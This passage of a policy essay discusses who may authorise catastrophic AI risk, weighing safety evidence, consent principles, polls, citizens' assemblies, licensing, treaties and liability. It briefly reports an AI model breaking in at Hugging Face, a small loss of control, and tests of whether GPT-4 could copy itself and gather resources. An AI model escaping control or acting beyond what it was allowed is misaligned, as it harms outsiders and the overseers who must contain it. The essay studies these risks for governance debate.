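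Häggström gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. This reminded him of the last page of the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, which ended in much the same way. But the physicists had a better basis for their conclusion, because they could calculate how fast the burning air would lose heat, whereas OpenAI had mainly tried the model out and seen it fail.

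Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence that an AI system is safe, from strongest to weakest. The strongest is a mathematical proof that the harm is impossible, followed by a theory good enough to estimate the risk precisely. He believes the first is out of reach for AI and the second probably is too. Next comes a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing. Extensive tests that look for dangerous abilities and find none rank below that. Arguments that no independent person has examined are near the bottom, and "vibes", a general feeling that the system is probably fine, come last.

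Häggström's demand for proof might be impossible to meet, in which case it would amount to a ban on advanced AI. Thierer's rule, however, relies on fixing problems after they appear. That works for a faulty app, or even a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because somebody can withdraw the product and compensate the victims, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence from developers whose possible mistakes would be harder to reverse, and to let most AI products go on sale without special permission.

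Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and still deny that any AI system is likely to make an irreversible mistake. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to each side. A small loss of control has now happened, but people discovered the attack and no catastrophe followed, much as one would expect on the normal-technology view. We cannot infer from this case whether people would contain a far more capable system.

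A developer who believes the danger is real cannot justify going ahead by pointing out that other experts disagree, even if those experts turn out to be right. Some in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to promote his company, according to CBS News, but he says that his concerns are genuine. If they are, he cannot use this defence. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a tank contains poisonous gas should not open the valve beside a town. Doing so would be wrong even if the tank turned out to contain only steam, because he did not know that when he opened the valve.

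A company that sincerely shares the sceptics' view has a stronger case for going ahead. It may be right, but it would profit from being believed, so it should not be the only judge of whether the evidence is good enough. British nuclear inspectors do not let a company approve its own safety case, however confident its engineers are. Advocates of permissionless innovation would object that outside review causes delay and gives established companies a chance to obstruct newcomers. That is a reason to keep the review quick and to require it only for the few models whose failure could cause irreversible harm.

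## What would count as public authorisation of AI risk?

Outside reviewers can judge whether a company's safety case is sound, but they have no more authority than the company to accept the remaining risk for everyone else. That would take public authorisation. A population cannot consent as a patient does, but the conditions for a patient's consent suggest four tests for any procedure that decides on behalf of everyone. Do the people at risk take part, in person or through representatives they can remove? Are they told about the danger and the alternatives? Can they stop the project by collectively refusing? Can they withdraw permission later if the danger turns out to be greater than they thought?

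A decision can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Eurajoki's council could refuse Finland's nuclear waste, but could no longer withdraw its agreement by the time the tunnel reached the rock. A decision that passed all four tests would be legitimate, but it could still be unwise.

### Who has to be asked?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is hard to apply, because whom a decision affects depends on its outcome. If a town votes to build a smelter, the village downwind should have had a vote, but if the town votes against it, the village seems to have no claim because no smoke will reach it. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everybody whom any possible outcome might affect. Taken strictly, it would give almost everyone in the world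 a vote on almost everything.

Many people would reject the principle for that reason. The rival view, often called the all-subjected principle, is that only people who must obey a law are entitled to a say in making it. A state has to justify itself to the people it taxes and punishes, but Canadians have no right to vote in American elections just because American interest rates affect their mortgages. This view gives a definite electorate, and it seems to let Congress decide about American AI companies without asking anyone in Nigeria.

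A global catastrophe would affect everyone, however, so Goodin's conclusion is not extravagant in this case. Americans are about 4 per cent of the people it would affect, so a bare majority of Americans would be about 2 per cent of those people.

The all-subjected principle also gives Congress only limited support. It explains why Congress may bind Americans, who are subject to its laws. Nigerians are not, so a vote in Congress does not oblige them to accept the danger. A defender can say that the United States owes Nigerians protection rather than a vote. This is plausible for a polluted river, where a treaty or a court could set limits. But Congress would then have to show that it had protected Nigerians, and approving the risk would not show that.

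Campaigners who want to include everyone often ask for something weaker than a vote. Citizens' Track on AI, which promotes public deliberation, wants communities' decisions about AI to be "informed by everyone who they affect". A council could meet that standard by hearing from everyone affected and still overrule them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI, but some of their sponsors are not neutral. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict rules. Its main finding is that 64 per cent of adults think nobody should develop superhuman AI yet, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks that figure down and discloses that the Institute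 gives money to Transformer's publisher.

Anthropic, which sells AI, published a much larger survey by the polling company YouGov (Anthropic, 2026). Two universities with no obvious stake in the answer also asked about regulation, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Sponsor | Sample and dates | Subject of the question | Answers |
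|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | Never, 30%; only once it is safe and controllable, 34%; as quickly as possible, 5% |
| Anthropic | 51,993 people aged 16 or over, 1 November to 11 December 2025 | The three best ways to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest | Legal liability for companies, 47%; safety before growth, 44%; slowing development, 27% |
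| Annenberg | 1,330 adult citizens, 17 February to 20 March 2026 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | Too little, 65%; about right, 26%; too much, 8% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, 19 to 23 March 2026 | Whether the government does enough to regulate the use of AI | Not enough, 74%; enough, 13% |

The surveys seem to conflict on slowing AI development. In the Institute's survey, 64 per cent also wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, but only 27 per cent of Anthropic's respondents chose slowing development. The wording probably explains much of this difference. Few people will say that a company should continue with something not proven safe, so the Institute's question makes a pause easy to support. Anthropic's question assumes that development will continue, and slowing it had to compete with other remedies for three places. The same person could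 honestly support a pause in the first survey and not choose slowing in the second. Anthropic's sample is 26 times as large, which reduces its margin of error to 0.6 percentage points but doesn't correct for the effect of the wording.

Anthropic, itself an AI company, also reported that only 15 per cent of people trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on its list. By comparison, 43 per cent trusted independent experts.

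The two university polls agree fairly well, but they are about regulation in general. Someone who wants stricter rules may be thinking of jobs, which 64 per cent of Anthropic's respondents worried about. Anthropic found that people mentioned criminals, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Annenberg repeated its question in June and July, mostly to the same people, and 68 per cent now said the government had done too little. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that rise is not statistically significant.

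In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

Campaigners sometimes claim more than such figures support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the 95 per cent is everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including anyone who was unsure.

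None of these polls counts as public permission or refusal. The pollsters asked only Americans, told them little about the danger, and could not stop any project if the answer was no. Even if 64 per cent had said yes, a company could not have cited that as authority to go ahead. Still, polls are good evidence against a claim of hypothetical consent. A developer who says that people would agree if asked has to explain why so many respondents disagreed.

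Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. These answers help predict which bodies the public would accept, but whether people trust a body doesn't determine whether it has the right to decide for them.

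### Proposals for obtaining permission

Several proposals would give the public, or someone acting for it, more control. The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Since then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown, in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, cites their letter and proposes a global citizens' assembly.

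| Proposal | Who takes part | How they learn about the risk | Can they stop a project? | Can they withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "The public", undefined | Scientists must first agree that it is safe | Yes | Not stated |
| Licensing by Congress | Americans, through their representatives | Hearings and official reports | Yes, in the United States | Yes, by revoking licences |
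| Citizens' assembly | A small group chosen by lot | Lectures and witnesses | Only if a government agrees to obey | Only if it meets again |
| International agreement | Governments | Inspectors | Yes, among members | Depends on the terms |
| Employees' letter | Company staff | Their own work | No | No |
| Liability and insurance | Victims, courts and insurers | Evidence from accidents | Only if an insurer refuses cover | No |

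The Statement's signatories include Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition means that voters would not have to judge the engineering themselves. The second makes refusal the default, so a developer could not treat public silence as consent.

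One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the Statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but understates the second, under which the public could reject a system that scientists thought safe. Nobody has defined "buy-in". It might mean 51 per cent of Americans in a poll or two thirds of voters in every country, and these thresholds would give very different people the power to refuse. The Statement also does not specify what should happen if the public agrees and later changes its mind.

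### A licence from the legislature

A legislature could require a licence to train or release the most capable models. Sargent and colleagues describe proposals to let only organisations that meet strict safety and security requirements run such models, with monitoring like that of nuclear plants. Anthropic itself has proposed compulsory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous AI.

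Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency. In November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, Sanders called on the "new Democratic majority" to pass a pause and a ban. Any such law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

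Members of Congress can summon witnesses, forbid a project and change the law later, so licensing does well on every criterion except including the 96 per cent of people at risk who live outside the United States. Legislators who only make a company publish its plans have not said how much danger it may impose, so it is hard to say what they have authorised. There is still some force in the argument that they authorised AI development by choosing lighter rules, because California's legislators considered catastrophic risk before deciding to require disclosure, and a law can bind people who would have preferred a stricter one. A licence would be clearer, provided that the law stated the level of risk the agency could accept and did not leave officials to decide what counts as safe enough.

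An agency that revokes a licence can order a company to switch off a model in a data centre, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already copied onto their own computers. Permission would therefore have to come in stages, with separate decisions on training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it. The decision before training matters most if, as at Hugging Face, a model can harm outsiders while its makers are still testing it.

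### Forty people in Lausanne

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear. They work slowly, which is an advantage when their task is not to diagnose a technical emergency.

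The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the results of one such assembly, which met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them volunteered to give up two weekends. The organisers then chose 40 of the volunteers by a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics. This partly corrected for who volunteered. About 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire had been to university, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers and 38 per cent of the final group.

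The members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses. None sets a limit on catastrophic risk or addresses whether anybody should build superintelligence, yet 63 per cent of the people who answered the questionnaire had been concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members chose their own priorities, and perhaps cared more about work and privacy. But an assembly can authorise a particular risk only if somebody has explained that risk to its members and asked them about it.

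On average, the members left with a more favourable view of AI than they had before. The host, an AI research centre, also helped to pay for the event, so a sceptic may suspect it of bias, although the members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

Other panels have been similarly limited. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 panel of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, not the most capable general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy and technology in November 2026. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which leaves it free to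 reject them. The Cambridge board's advice on gene splicing had more effect because the city council made it law.

An assembly that meets only once also cannot withdraw its authorisation later. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that judged air pollution important and climate change a problem for the distant future. Governments might have cited that conclusion for decades. A permanent assembly could revise its view, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends that Britain set one up.

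### Asking the whole world

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-stage consultation. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want the technology to do and what it should never do. One of them, OpenAI, reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, far more people than any government can question at once. People would then debate the results with each other online. Finally, national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly. The outcome would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

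She accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and the companies would control the software that summarised users' answers. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without starting again. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect set of principles, but it would be a poor one for permission to run a catastrophic risk, because the people left out might not live to correct the mistake.

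In 2023 Anthropic, working with a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its model. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies running such exercises let people suggest changes to AI but never ask whether it should be built at all, and that the companies decide what to do with the answers. If so, the people consulted have no way to refuse. Landemore's question about what AI should never do comes closer to letting people refuse, but a company could still ignore their answers.

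Governments could bind the companies by treaty. ControlAI, a campaign group, has asked Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence, and members of parliament from several parties support the request. Sargent and colleagues describe a less drastic scheme modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which an international body would keep a register of approved operators and inspect their training sites. Amodei has said he might favour joint oversight by elected governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could.

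Governments might agree to slow down if each expected the others to do the same. Landemore and Tang think the AI race resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the stag escapes. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks there is a probability p that the other will slow down, then slowing down is worth 10p to it on average, so it does better to slow down when p is above 40 per cent. Inspections that raise each country's confidence above that level would make slowing down worthwhile without a world government to enforce it.

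This works only if both governments value a shared slowdown more than winning. If one government believed a lead over a rival that had slowed down was worth 12, it would race even if it trusted the rival completely. The essay's answer is that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether a treaty is possible therefore depends partly on whether governments believe the warnings.

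Treaties often let a member leave after giving notice, but a country that left a treaty banning superintelligence would be free to build it. People at risk need a way to withdraw permission, so a treaty that allowed some development would have to let members halt that development, not just leave the treaty.

"Pacing the Frontier" is best understood as testimony. The employees who support it know more than most voters about what their companies are building, and a slowdown could cost them money, so their warning deserves weight. But 1,300 employees of a few companies cannot give or refuse permission on the public's behalf, and they have sensibly asked a government to act.

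### Could companies pay instead of asking?

Nearly half of Anthropic's respondents wanted companies to be legally liable for harm, and some scholars think liability could achieve much of what regulation would. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that AI developers should pay for certain harms even if nobody could prove carelessness. Because no court can collect damages after a catastrophe, he wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that show the developer was also risking something much worse. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

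Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The minor accident is a hundred times as likely as the disaster, so to make the developer face the full expected cost, a court should charge it a hundredth of the disaster's cost for each minor accident. At $10 million a death, that charge is $100 billion. A very large company might be able to pay it, and the prospect would give the company a strong reason to find the flaw before it causes an accident.

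If the disaster would kill eight billion people, the same calculation gives $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. No company or insurer could pay that. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a developer, making its model more dangerous costs it nothing extra. The method also depends on a minor accident happening before the disaster.

An insurer could stop a release by refusing cover, but it would do so to protect its own money, and a disaster that left nobody to make a claim would cost it nothing. Liability is still worth having for lesser harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that British law gives AI developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though the developers are often better placed to prevent harm. But a developer can pay for the damage it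 causes without having asked anyone's permission to take the risk.

### Should the public decide at all?

Even a perfect global vote would expose some people to a danger they had voted against. If 60 per cent of the world's adults accepted a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, the other 40 per cent would still face that chance, and nobody can waive another person's right not to be killed. Majorities do impose smaller risks on dissenters, as when they vote to build a motorway, and government would be impossible if they couldn't. A constitution could set a ceiling on the risk that any majority may impose, much as HSE's upper limit applies whatever the benefits. A majority, perhaps a large one, could decide on risks below the ceiling. It would be best to choose the ceiling before anyone proposes a particular project, as Kent advised for physics experiments.

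Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American website, argues that voters should not decide on AI. Its reasons are that fear outweighs everything else, most people cannot foresee what a technology will become, and a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing. On this view, the market is already a kind of democracy because customers reward the inventions they want.

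Ignorance does not seem to explain voters' concern about AI, although they do know little about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. But 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Some of the first group may overrate their knowledge, since Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a gap between what people know and what they think they know. The Swiss members, however, grew more favourable to AI as they learned about it, which we would not expect if public deliberation only spread fear.

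Voters only have to judge, directly or through representatives, whether the benefits are worth the risk. They do not have to estimate the risk themselves. Townhall's praise for the American founders, who filtered democracy through elected representatives, supports leaving the decision to Congress rather than to companies. The market is no substitute for a political decision, because only customers influence it, and richer customers have more influence.

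Other governments may never ask their people whether they accept the risk. If Americans voted to stop and China carried on, Americans would have given up the benefits and kept much of the danger. This is a good reason to negotiate, and to make restraint conditional on what rivals do. But a government's failure to consult its people matters less when it bans a risk than when it permits one. An unelected government that agrees not to build something dangerous spares its people a risk, and they may be glad of it without having been consulted. The same government's signature on a treaty accepting a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be very weak evidence that its people had accepted that risk.

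But restraint also harms people if it delays a cure they need. In Anthropic's survey, 48 per cent of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 57 per cent told Annenberg that they expected it to benefit medical research. The Statement's supporters answer that specialised tools could deliver such cures without superintelligence, in which case a ban would do patients little harm. But a ban could harm them greatly if Bostrom is right that only superintelligence is likely to defeat ageing.

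A ban should therefore have to pass the same tests as permission. Patients and people in poor countries should help decide on it, be told what they might lose, and be able to oppose it and have it lifted. A law that lapsed unless legislators renewed it every two years would give these groups a regular chance to object, though that chance would come too late for those who died before a renewal vote.
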